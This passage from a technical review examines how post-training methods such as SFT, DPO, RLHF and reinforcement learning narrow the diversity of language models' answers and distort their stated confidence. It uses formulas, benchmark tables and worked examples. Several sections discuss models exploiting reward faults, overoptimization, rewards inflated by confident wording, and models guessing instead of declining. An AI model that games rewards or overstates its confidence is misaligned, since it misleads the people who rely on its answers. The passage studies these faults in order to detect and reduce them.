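The researchers also measured the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3 70B, an open model, at successive stages of its training. With direct requests, the diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed near 30% from SFT onwards, so the trained model could still produce much of the variety it no longer showed when asked directly. The largest fall with direct requests came during SFT, before any preference training, so the raters' comparisons cannot explain it.

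Verbalized sampling can also recover frequencies. When Claude 4 Sonnet named American states and gave each a probability, the average of its distributions over ten trials had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus. But matching how often states are named in web text does not show that the model would match a population's opinions.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling, which asks for probabilities along with the answers, had no consistent advantage over a plain request for a list of all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 92.8% with the plain list and 87.2% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. With the instructions in the system prompt, the figures were 76.3% and 77.6%. For Llama 8B, adding probabilities helped slightly with the first prompt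 and more with the second. A fair test of verbalized sampling therefore needs a comparison with a plain list as well as with single requests.

The method also has no memory across requests. One call may return five different names for a character, but the next can return the same five. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories with placeholders for the names. The models then proposed several sets of names with probabilities, and a program drew one set. This made it 89% less likely, on average, that two characters across the stories shared a name. A penalty on names that the model had often used before brought the reduction to 95%. Banning a fixed list of overused names worked less well, because the models began to overuse other names.

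Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that generating several candidates takes more time and tokens, and that weaker models sometimes write worse responses under the more complex instructions.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A reward model may also score a response higher because the response expresses confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by attaching different confidence scores to the same response. They took pairs of preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added a prompt that explained a confidence scale from 0 to 10. One copy of each response ended with a random score from 7 to 10, and the other with a score from 0 to 3.

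In the researchers' main test, both models, a reward model and a DPO model used as one, consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, for rejected responses as well as preferred ones. When the researchers attached the high confidence score to the rejected response and the low one to the preferred response, the models gave the rejected response the higher reward much more often than they had without confidence scores.

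Because the copies were otherwise identical, the confidence score must have caused the difference. The test does not show that human raters have the same bias. Leng and colleagues note that preference data rarely contains explicit confidence scores, so the reward models may have extrapolated from other features of good answers. The test used numerical scores, so phrases such as "I am certain" would need a separate test.

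If the confident copy's reward is 0.5 higher than the hesitant one's, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the confident copy over the hesitant one by e⁵, or about 148. This changes the confidence the model states, but not necessarily its predictive distribution over answers. A model could sample two answers equally often and still write "confidence: 10" after each.

Leng and colleagues tried two changes to RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, further trains the reward model on responses with attached confidence scores. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, each with a high score h and a low score l, the loss is

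$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(y_w,h)-r(y_w,l)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(r(y_l,l)-r(y_l,h)\big).$$

The loss trains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. Preferred responses can be incorrect, so when both responses in a pair are wrong, the loss still rewards high confidence in the preferred one.

The second change, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, computes the reward r̂ of the remaining text, and compares that with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. With the stated confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

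$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

High confidence therefore earns a bonus on responses that score above average and a penalty on the rest.

The table gives the ECE of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence when the model answered without step-by-step reasoning. The control run used the original reward model, but a quarter of its single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score.

| Data set | SFT | PPO | Control run | PPO-M | PPO-C |
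|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

The control run is the best evidence that the reward model's bias reaches the trained model. The control run had a higher ECE than ordinary PPO on five of the six data sets, and its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

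Ordinary PPO, however, had a lower ECE than SFT on four of the six data sets, apparently because accuracy rose more than confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, PPO raised average confidence on all six data sets, but by less than two percentage points on each.

Both remedies reduced ECE on every data set in the table, mostly by making the model less confident overall. They did much less to help it tell its right answers from its wrong ones. AUC measures this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the data sets, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.59 for PPO-C and from 0.49 to 0.65 for ordinary PPO.

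PPO-C also does not reward a model for reporting its actual probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to its response scoring one point above average and 40% to it scoring one point below. The expected bonus is 0.4(s − 0.5), where s is the stated confidence, so it is highest at 100% rather than 60%. The expected value of a reward based on the Brier score would be highest at 60%.

Models trained with PPO-M and PPO-C followed instructions about as well as those trained with ordinary PPO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama 3 8B scored 7.34 after SFT, 8.00 after PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On the harder Arena-Hard test, the scores were 14.6 for PPO, 14.1 for PPO-M and 13.7 for PPO-C.

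The researchers also added the PPO-M loss to DPO. For Mistral 7B answering directly, this reduced ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.177 to 0.051, but raised it on SciQ from 0.085 to 0.097. Some of the improvement on CommonsenseQA came from the additional data, since further ordinary DPO on the same pairs reduced ECE there to 0.116.

The 2026 comparison of base and instruction-tuned models mentioned earlier also found worse calibration after tuning, but it did not test whether a reward model was responsible.

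### Rewards for the likeliest answer

Even an error-free check of correctness can favour a narrow distribution. Suppose a model faces many questions that it cannot tell apart, and A is correct for 60% of them and B for 40%. If it answers A with probability s, its expected accuracy is

$$0.6s+0.4(1-s)=0.4+0.2s.$$

This is a straight line, so the best choice is s = 1. A model that always answers A has an expected reward of 0.60, whereas one that gives each answer with its true probability has 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. But the expected log score is best at s = 0.6. The model that always answers A gives A a probability of 100% and is right 60% of the time, so the ECE of its predictive distribution is 0.40.

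The same reward favours guessing over answering "I don't know". If "I don't know" scores 0, an answer with a 5% chance of being right scores higher, at 0.05 on average. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. Above that threshold, always giving the most likely answer still scores highest on average, so the deduction reduces guessing but does not restore the 60/40 split.

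A developer can check a reward for this fault by collecting questions the model often gets wrong and calculating the average reward of three strategies: always giving the most common answer, sampling answers in proportion to their true probabilities, and declining to answer. If the first strategy always earns the most, successful training will make the model guess the most common answer every time.

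Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, penalizes wrong answers in AA-Omniscience, its test of 6,000 factual questions, to discourage guessing. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed instead of declining.

| Model | Hallucination rate, 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (maximum effort) | 92% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
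| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% |
| MiniCPM5-1B (no reasoning) | 1% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a November article by the company, and those for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A model does not have to guess often to be accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without reducing accuracy. A low rate does not show that a model knows more, since a model that declines every question scores 0%. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

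These results do not show what caused the differences, because they describe finished models whose developers may have changed the rewards, the fine-tuning examples or both. They also do not measure narrowing, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has the same hallucination rate as one that gives a different wrong answer every time.

### Overoptimization and the KL penalty

A reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so Lambert warns that training is prone to *overoptimization*, in which the measured reward keeps rising but the responses stop improving or get worse. All three faults grow in this way as β falls. In the table below, the typicality bias is α = 0.1, the confident wording gets a bonus of 0.1, and the accuracy reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The reference policy splits probability 60/40 in the first and third cases and 50/50 in the second.

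| β | Typical answer, equally useful | Confident wording, same answer | Likelier answer, accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0% | 52.5% | 64.7% |
| 0.1 | 69.2% | 73.1% | 91.7% |
| 0.01 | 98.9% | 99.995% | above 99.9999% |

Raising β weakens all three effects, but it also weakens the useful part of the reward. It cannot make the model broader than its reference, because the typicality exponent stays above 1 however large β is. The penalty pulls the model towards that reference, which already favours the typical answer.

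A KL penalty can fail more severely if the reward model greatly overrates a few responses. Suppose it overrates by 10,000 points a response that the reference model gives once in 100 million samples. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises its average reward by about 100 points. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.13 nats. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at that divergence could gain more than about 0.5 points from them.

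Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are relatively common, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the severe failure is more of a concern for future rewards than for those models.

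But light tails do not prevent narrowing. The bonuses in the table never exceed 0.2, and a very useful policy can still give the same answer every time. A developer can detect the problem by measuring three things at several checkpoints of a training run: how often the model chooses the reference policy's most likely answer from a set of equally good ones, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, and how often it declines questions. If either of the first two rises, or the third falls, while the reward increases and accuracy does not, the model is probably exploiting the corresponding fault. Longer training with the same reward would then make the problem worse.

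## Finding the training stage that narrows a model

A finished chat model has usually gone through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, so testing only that model can't reveal which stage narrowed it. If the developer released a checkpoint from each stage, a tester can run the same prompts on all of them, at the same temperature and top-p limit, and see which stage changes the distribution.

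The change at each stage depends on the stages before it. If SFT raises answer A from 80% to 99% and lowers answer B from 20% to 1%, DPO can lower B by at most one more percentage point, even if it would have removed all 20 without SFT. Comparing checkpoints therefore shows at which stage a model lost variety, but not what each method would do from the same starting point. Measuring that requires training separate copies of one model, one with each method, and developers rarely release such copies.

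Another test adds a quarter or a half of the *update* (the tuned model's weights minus the base model's) to the base weights. The resulting models show whether narrowing grows with the size of the update.

### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The checkpoints are the base model and three lines of training that lead from it:

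- The reasoning line had SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty followed.
- The instruction line went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples came from more sources, including several GPT models.
- The RL-Zero line consists of six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

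The table shows how much of the base model's variety, measured by embedding distance, each stage removed or restored on average.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruction | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The 38% loss in the instruction line does not show what SFT on broader data would do to a base model, because this line started from the reasoning line's SFT model. That model had already lost 62%, and the second round of SFT restored 24 percentage points. Karouzos and colleagues think the larger number of sources probably explains the recovery, but they accept that it also reflects retraining a collapsed model.

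The different starting points also explain part of the gap between the two DPO figures. DPO removed about 37% of the variety remaining in the instruction line and 11% of that remaining in the reasoning line. The two lines also used different preference data. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between tasks. In the instruction line, DPO removed 63% of the base model's variety on CRUXEval, a test of predicting a program's output. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO restored 21%, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

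The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it looks, because most of these models had changed little. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished reasoning model. A version trained for longer on code changed more, and its accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its answers overall were as varied as the base model's, but its correct programs were more alike, with an embedding distance of 0.07 instead of 0.12.

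*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning reduces variety. It compared models during training with the base model on the training questions, using equal numbers of samples. The trained models gave fewer distinct answers, especially to questions they had not yet solved, and eventually solved fewer questions in total than the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues tested two other explanations for Olmo 3's loss of variety. Lowering the base model's temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduced its variety by 11% on average, far less than the 62% lost in SFT. They also made the reasoning models answer without reasoning first. They conclude that this never restored variety, which is true of most tasks but not of summaries. On one set of summaries, the embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Those summaries also became much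 worse, so some of the added variety probably came from errors.

### Separating removed errors from real narrowing

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate real narrowing from the removal of errors. On tasks with checkable answers, they measured the embedding distance between all 16 responses to a prompt, then between only the correct ones. If the loss of diversity came only from removing errors, the distance between correct responses would stay the same.

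The table compares the base model with the finished instruction model. The last column is the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the fall that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
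| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, then, most of the lost variety was among correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues report a share of 38% for MBPP, but their own measurements give 62% for this model and 65% for the reasoning model.

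The comparison could understate the narrowing because the two models do not solve the same problems. The base model's correct answers come mostly from easier problems, which may have fewer different solutions. HumanEval is the extreme case. The base model solved only 14% of its problems even once in 16 attempts, so the 10% in the table is based on few problems.

Losing variety makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one. With 16 samples per problem, this raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%. The reasoning model gained only 0.4 percentage points, partly because it was already at 93%. A fairer comparison is between the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the reasoning model with its reasoning turned off, which each solved about 49% of the algebra problems. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers, and taking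 the most common answer raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the reasoning model.

Correctness checks can't separate the effects for stories, but quality clearly improved. GPT-4.1 mini, as judge, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but the judge preferred theirs only about half the time.

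### Stage by stage in OLMo-2

Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, the previous generation of the family, by asking for single draws from five stated distributions. The average TV distance from the target rose at every stage:

| Checkpoint | Mean TV distance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | |
| After SFT | 0.321 | +0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | +0.090 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 | +0.031 |

A model that always gave the most likely answer would score 0.54 on these targets. The base model was already far from a perfect sampler, and SFT and DPO raised the score further by almost equal amounts. Repeating the test with another random seed gave the same order of checkpoints.

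They also compared base and tuned versions of three other models. For Mistral 7B v0.3, whose developer describes SFT but no RLHF, the mean distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45. It rose less for Llama 3.1 8B, which did have RLHF, from 0.19 to 0.34. If the public description of Mistral's training is complete, the fault can therefore occur without preference training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance rose from 0.20 to 0.54, and the model always gave a single answer.

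More training does not necessarily cause the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and was trained on trillions more non-instruction tokens. Its mean distance was 0.17, slightly better than the base model's.

One difficulty with these comparisons is that the base models saw three worked examples, while the tuned models received the question in their chat template. When Jang and colleagues varied the size of the weight update, they removed this difference by giving every model the same three examples. Applying a fraction of 0 of the update gives the base model, 1 gives the released tuned model, and 1.25 goes beyond it.

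| Fraction of the update | OLMo-2 SFT: TV distance | OLMo-2 SFT: top answer's probability | Qwen2.5 Instruct: TV distance | Qwen2.5 Instruct: top answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 40% | 0.198 | 59% |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 40% | 0.248 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 43% | 0.291 | 64% |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 46% | 0.379 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.317 | 48% | 0.459 | 85% |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 55% | 0.519 | 95% |

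The distance grew with the update in both models, so most of the problem comes from the change in weights. The chat template also matters for Qwen2.5 Instruct, which scored 0.540 with its template and 0.459 without it, so the change of prompt accounts for about a quarter of its gap from the base model. After SFT, OLMo-2 scored almost the same with or without its template.

The two models went wrong in different ways, as the top answer's probability shows. A perfect sampler would give the top answer an average probability of 46% on these targets. Qwen2.5 Instruct gave it 85%, which is clear narrowing. OLMo-2 gave it 48% after SFT, close to the correct average, so general over-concentration does not explain its larger TV distance. The model may have favoured the wrong options, or been too narrow on some targets and too broad on others.

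The test also cannot show which part of the training data or loss produced the update. But it suggests that some of the damage can be reversed without retraining. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) builds on this with a method that restores selected layers of a post-trained model and increases the variety of its answers.

### Why the two studies differ

In Olmo 3's reasoning line, SFT caused nearly all the narrowing, while in OLMo-2, SFT and DPO had similar effects. The models come from different generations and were trained on different data. The reasoning line's SFT data also came from only two teachers, which probably gave the model a narrow distribution to match.

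The two studies also measured different things. Suppose the target is 80/20 and the base model answers 60/40. SFT moves the model to 80/20, and DPO then moves it to 99/1. The effective number of answers falls at both stages, from 1.96 to 1.65 to 1.06. The TV distance from the target goes from 0.20 to 0, then up to 0.19. A measure of variety would therefore show narrowing at both stages, but only DPO made the model sample the target less accurately. Embedding distances between long texts also depend on structure and subject matter, which a number from 1 to 5 doesn't have.

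The sampling settings also differed. Jang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, while Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 with a top-p limit. The lower temperature and the limit both push an already narrow distribution closer to a single answer, so they can hide further narrowing at later stages. With both applied, splits of 95/5 and 99/1 each become 100/0.

Other comparisons fit the view that the loss is spread over several stages. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found, using tests specified in advance, that variety fell at SFT, DPO and RLVR on two sets of prompts. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that responses to open-ended requests were already strikingly similar after SFT.

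*The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested Mistral 7B before fine-tuning, after SFT, and after subsequent DPO at β = 0.1, drawing ten responses to each of 200 questions and grouping those that shared many words. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 for the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages contributed about equally. The paper attributes the narrowing to DPO on the basis of complete collapse, where all ten responses fall into one group. The rate of complete collapse was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

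A developer who examines only preference training can therefore miss a large part of the narrowing. The evidence does not support a general rule about which stage causes it.

### One-sided data in any stage

The studies of released models cannot separate the effects of the training method from those of the data. Dierking and colleagues controlled the data by training models towards one side of a disagreement with different methods and comparing the results. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposing values. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. The set covers six value dimensions, and they trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each dimension, for a total of 12 runs per setting.

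They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. With all three methods, the side favoured in training came to dominate the models' answers to neutral questions. This also happened on questions about work and family, which the training data excluded, and when the models answered in their own words. So any of these methods can narrow a model if the training data favour one side. These data were far more one-sided than ordinary post-training data, so we can infer little about released models from the size of the effect.

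Like SFT, DPO and RLHF also made the models less able to take the other side when told to, and the effect was stronger with a weaker KL penalty. (The β in the paper is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value there means a weaker penalty.)

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether a model fails because it can no longer identify which answer expresses the requested view, or because it can identify that answer but does not give it. They showed each model a description of one side and asked which answer matched it. On most questions where the model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed to match the answer to the description.

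They then took the final Llama 3.1 models from SFT, which had almost completely lost both abilities, and trained them only on recognition questions. After a few updates, the models recognized and followed both sides on more than 90% of unseen questions, while their answers to neutral questions mostly stayed on the trained side. A developer can therefore restore a model's ability to give other answers without changing its narrow default. But the recognition questions resembled the test instructions, so some of the improvement may come from practice with similar prompts.

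The multiple-choice results may exaggerate the loss, because some models that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words. That ability also declined with further training. Each setting had only one run, so the study does not show how much the results vary by chance.

### When the reference policy is already narrow

If SFT has already narrowed the model that serves as the reference policy, the KL penalty preserves the narrowing.

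Suppose the population is split 80/20 between answers A and B, and SFT has moved the model to 95/5. If the reward is equal for both answers, the optimum stays at 95/5 for any β. If the reward reflects the raters' 80/20 preference, the odds rule gives 98.7% for A at β = 1, and raising β only brings the optimum back towards 95%. To return to 80/20, the reward for B would have to exceed the reward for A by 1.56β, although most raters prefer A.

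Removing the KL penalty does not restore the lost answers either. Olmo 3's reasoning line had no such penalty during reinforcement learning, and it regained only 4 of the 66 points it had lost.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that the penalty can work well with a broad reference. The paper reports training Qwen2.5-0.5B on several tasks with β between 0.001 and 0.3. On a task called PantryPlan, the model's diversity score was 0.91 before training and 0.93 after training at β = 0.3. The trained model also solved slightly more problems within eight attempts than a model trained by replaying correct solutions found earlier. On a mathematical task, however, the same β held back learning, and the model solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for replay.

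*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) explains this drawback theoretically. The penalty preserves correct steps that the base model already takes, but it also stops a correct step from becoming common if the base model rarely takes it. A reference policy therefore has to be varied and reasonably capable.

A developer should measure the SFT model against the target distribution before starting preference training. The model may be too narrow, but some fine-tuned models spread their answers too widely instead. If the model is too narrow, the developer can broaden its training examples, for instance by drawing them from more sources, or use an earlier checkpoint as the reference. An earlier checkpoint may be more varied, but the penalty will also pull the model towards the checkpoint's weaker instruction following.

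Dierking and colleagues propose keeping the usual reference and adding a second penalty for departing from a chosen distribution over viewpoints. If γ is the weight of this penalty, the optimal share of each viewpoint is proportional to

$$p_{RLHF}^{\,\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\; q^{\,\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)},$$

where p_RLHF is the viewpoint's share under ordinary RLHF and q its target share. With ordinary RLHF at 99/1 and a target of 80/20, equal weights give 95/5, and a γ nine times as large as β gives 85/15. The second penalty changes how often each viewpoint appears, but not which responses the model prefers within a viewpoint. In two preliminary tests on Llama 3 8B, a practical version moved the model's answers on one value dimension closer to the target while a reward shifted its answers on another.

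## Changing the preference objective to keep more of the distribution

A developer can keep the preference data or the automatic correctness check and change the training objective. Several research groups have proposed objectives whose optimal policy is broader than that of the standard objective. Some only increase entropy, some give all good answers equal probability, and a few try to match the share of raters who prefer each answer.

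### Soft Preference Learning

The KL penalty is a cross-entropy, which is high when the policy gives responses that are unlikely under the reference, minus the policy's entropy:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})=H(\pi,\pi_{ref})-H(\pi).$$

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the remedy of Slocum and colleagues, weights the two terms separately:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(y)+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{ref}).$$

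Here α is the weight of the entropy and has nothing to do with the typicality bias discussed earlier. Setting α = β restores the standard objective. Collecting the terms gives

$$J(\pi)=-\alpha\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}},$$

so, by the same argument as before, the optimum is proportional to the denominator. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, the odds rule becomes

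$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The table shows the optimal probability of A in the 80/20 example at β = 0.1.

| α | α/β | Reference gives A 20% | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 1 | 99.9996% | 99.9999% | 99.99998% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.95% |
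| 0.4 | 4 | 95.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 77.7% | 80% | 82.1% |

At α = 1 with an even reference, the model matches the raters exactly for any β. With an uneven reference, the result depends on β. If the raters and the reference both split 80/20, the optimum at α = 1 puts 94.1% on the majority answer for β = 1, 82.1% for β = 0.1 and exactly 80% for β = 0. A small β reduces this double counting of the same opinion, but only β = 0 eliminates it.

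Xiao and colleagues had proposed the β = 0 case in 2024 under the name preference matching RLHF. It maximizes the reward plus the entropy, with no reference term. They measured the KL divergence between the trained policy and the distribution implied by the reward model. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with their method; for OPT-1.3B, it was 1.16 and 0.68. The divergence is still large with their method, so the trained models did not reach the proportional optimum.

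### What the objective scores at α = 1

Slocum and colleagues state that SPL with α = 1 "is a proper scoring rule, weighted by a reference policy prior". Their DPO-style version of the loss helps to explain this claim:

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{ref}(y_w)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l)}\right).$$

If α = 1 and the reference gives both responses the same probability, the logistic function reduces to

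$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)}.$$

At α = 1, SPL's loss is the log score of how often the model would give the preferred response if it had to choose between the two responses. The loss therefore scores the model's own sampling probabilities, which determine what users see. Ordinary DPO applies the log score only to a forecast computed from those probabilities.

With an uneven reference policy, the best forecast is still 80%, but the policy that produces it has odds of 4 × (reference odds)^β instead of 4. The phrase "weighted by a reference policy prior" covers this extra factor. The rule is strictly proper for the raters' shares themselves only if β = 0 or the reference is even.

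The reinforcement learning version has the same optimum, but it does not score observed outcomes. With a uniform reference distribution and α = 1, its objective equals −D_KL(π‖p) plus a constant, where p is the distribution implied by the reward model. Any error in the reward model therefore becomes part of the target distribution.

SPL has the same problems with preference data as DPO. It matches how often each answer is preferred rather than how often it is given, and does so only if a single set of rewards fits all the comparisons. When a pair has only one label, the loss still has no minimum, although it flattens much sooner than DPO's. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and α = 1, the gradient falls to about 1% of its starting value by the time A's probability reaches 99.3%.

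### Why intermediate settings work better

Slocum and colleagues found that SPL performs best between the standard setting and α = 1, which they attribute to noise in the labels. In HH-RLHF, the preference data they used for chat, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this disagreement may be random error. Giving extra weight to the majority then helps cancel out mistakes. If everyone agreed that answer A is correct but 20% of raters clicked the wrong button, the data would look exactly like the 80/20 survey question, and a model trained at α = 1 would give the wrong answer in 20% of its samples. SPL applies the same α to these errors as to real differences of opinion.

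The formula suggests another reason. Suppose a garbled response is e⁵⁰ times less likely than a good one under the reference, and its reward is 3 lower. Under the standard objective at β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes it e⁸⁰ times less likely. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is only e⁸, about 3,000, because the entropy term weakens the influence of both the reference and the reward. There are far more than 3,000 ways to garble a response, so garbled responses together could take most of the probability.

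Raising β to 1 would protect fluency by restoring the reference model's full influence, but it would also bring back the double counting. Xiao and colleagues had a related problem and applied their objective only to responses that resemble natural language. Proportional shares are therefore easier to obtain when the model chooses from a short list of answers than when it writes freely.

### Results of Soft Preference Learning

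In the chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and values of α/β from 1 to 11. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Pairing each of three diversity measures (embedding distance, logical disagreement and varied content) with each of three quality measures (Arena-Hard, a separate reward model and likelihood under the reference) gave nine comparisons. SPL had a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised sampling temperature in all nine. In six, it also beat DPO combined with filters that remove unlikely tokens, such as top-p sampling.

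In two-sentence stories about a doctor, DPO outputs kept repeating the same name and family relationship. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but introduced many strings that were not words. SPL at α/β = 2 increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage to the text. In a test of political opinions with 32 responses to each of 60 statements, DPO at temperature 1.4 and SPL at α/β = 2 produced a similar spread of views, but the SPL responses were more coherent.

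Slocum and colleagues attribute SPL's better coherence to how it changes the distribution. Its optimum is DPO's optimum with the probability of each whole response raised to the power β/α, so α/β acts as a "global" temperature. Unlike a temperature applied token by token, it never changes which of two responses is more likely.

But preserving the order does not guarantee good text. Suppose a model starts a response with X 60% of the time and with Y otherwise. After X, it gives one sensible ending with probability 70% or one of 30 nonsensical endings with probability 1% each. After Y, it always gives the same sensible ending. Nonsensical responses then make up 18% of the total. A token-level temperature of 2 raises this share to 43%, and a global temperature of 2 raises it to 64%. The formula alone therefore does not explain why SPL's text stayed coherent. Training may have stopped well short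 of the optimum.

In mathematics, the benefit appeared only when the problems were difficult and the model had many attempts. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and sampled 128 solutions to each of 400 problems, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from the harder MATH set. The table shows the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
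|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, medium | 128 | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K, easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| MATH, easy | 1 | 22.5% | 17.0% | 18.0% | 15.1% |

The better SPL setting on hard GSM8K problems was the worse one on hard MATH problems, so a developer would have to tune it for each task. With min-p sampling, which removes tokens much less likely than the most likely one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems. These SPL settings would also preserve almost none of a minority view's probability. At α/β = 1.1 and β = 0.1, the optimum for the 80/20 question still gives A a probability above 99.999%.

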